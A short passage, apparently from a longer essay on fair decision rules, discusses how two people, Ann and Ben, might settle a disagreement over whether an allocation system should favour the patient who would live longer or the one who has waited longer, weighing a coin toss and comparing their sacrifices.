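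It may be easier to solve there, because people who disagree about a particular case can often accept the same general rule. But agreeing to ignore working hours wouldn't settle what the system should do when one patient would live longer and the other has waited longer. Ann and Ben could agree to toss a coin in such cases. On the original numbers, Ann would then give up 1 and Ben 0.5, compared with each getting their own way. Whether Ann's sacrifice is larger depends, again, on how we compare her numbers with his.
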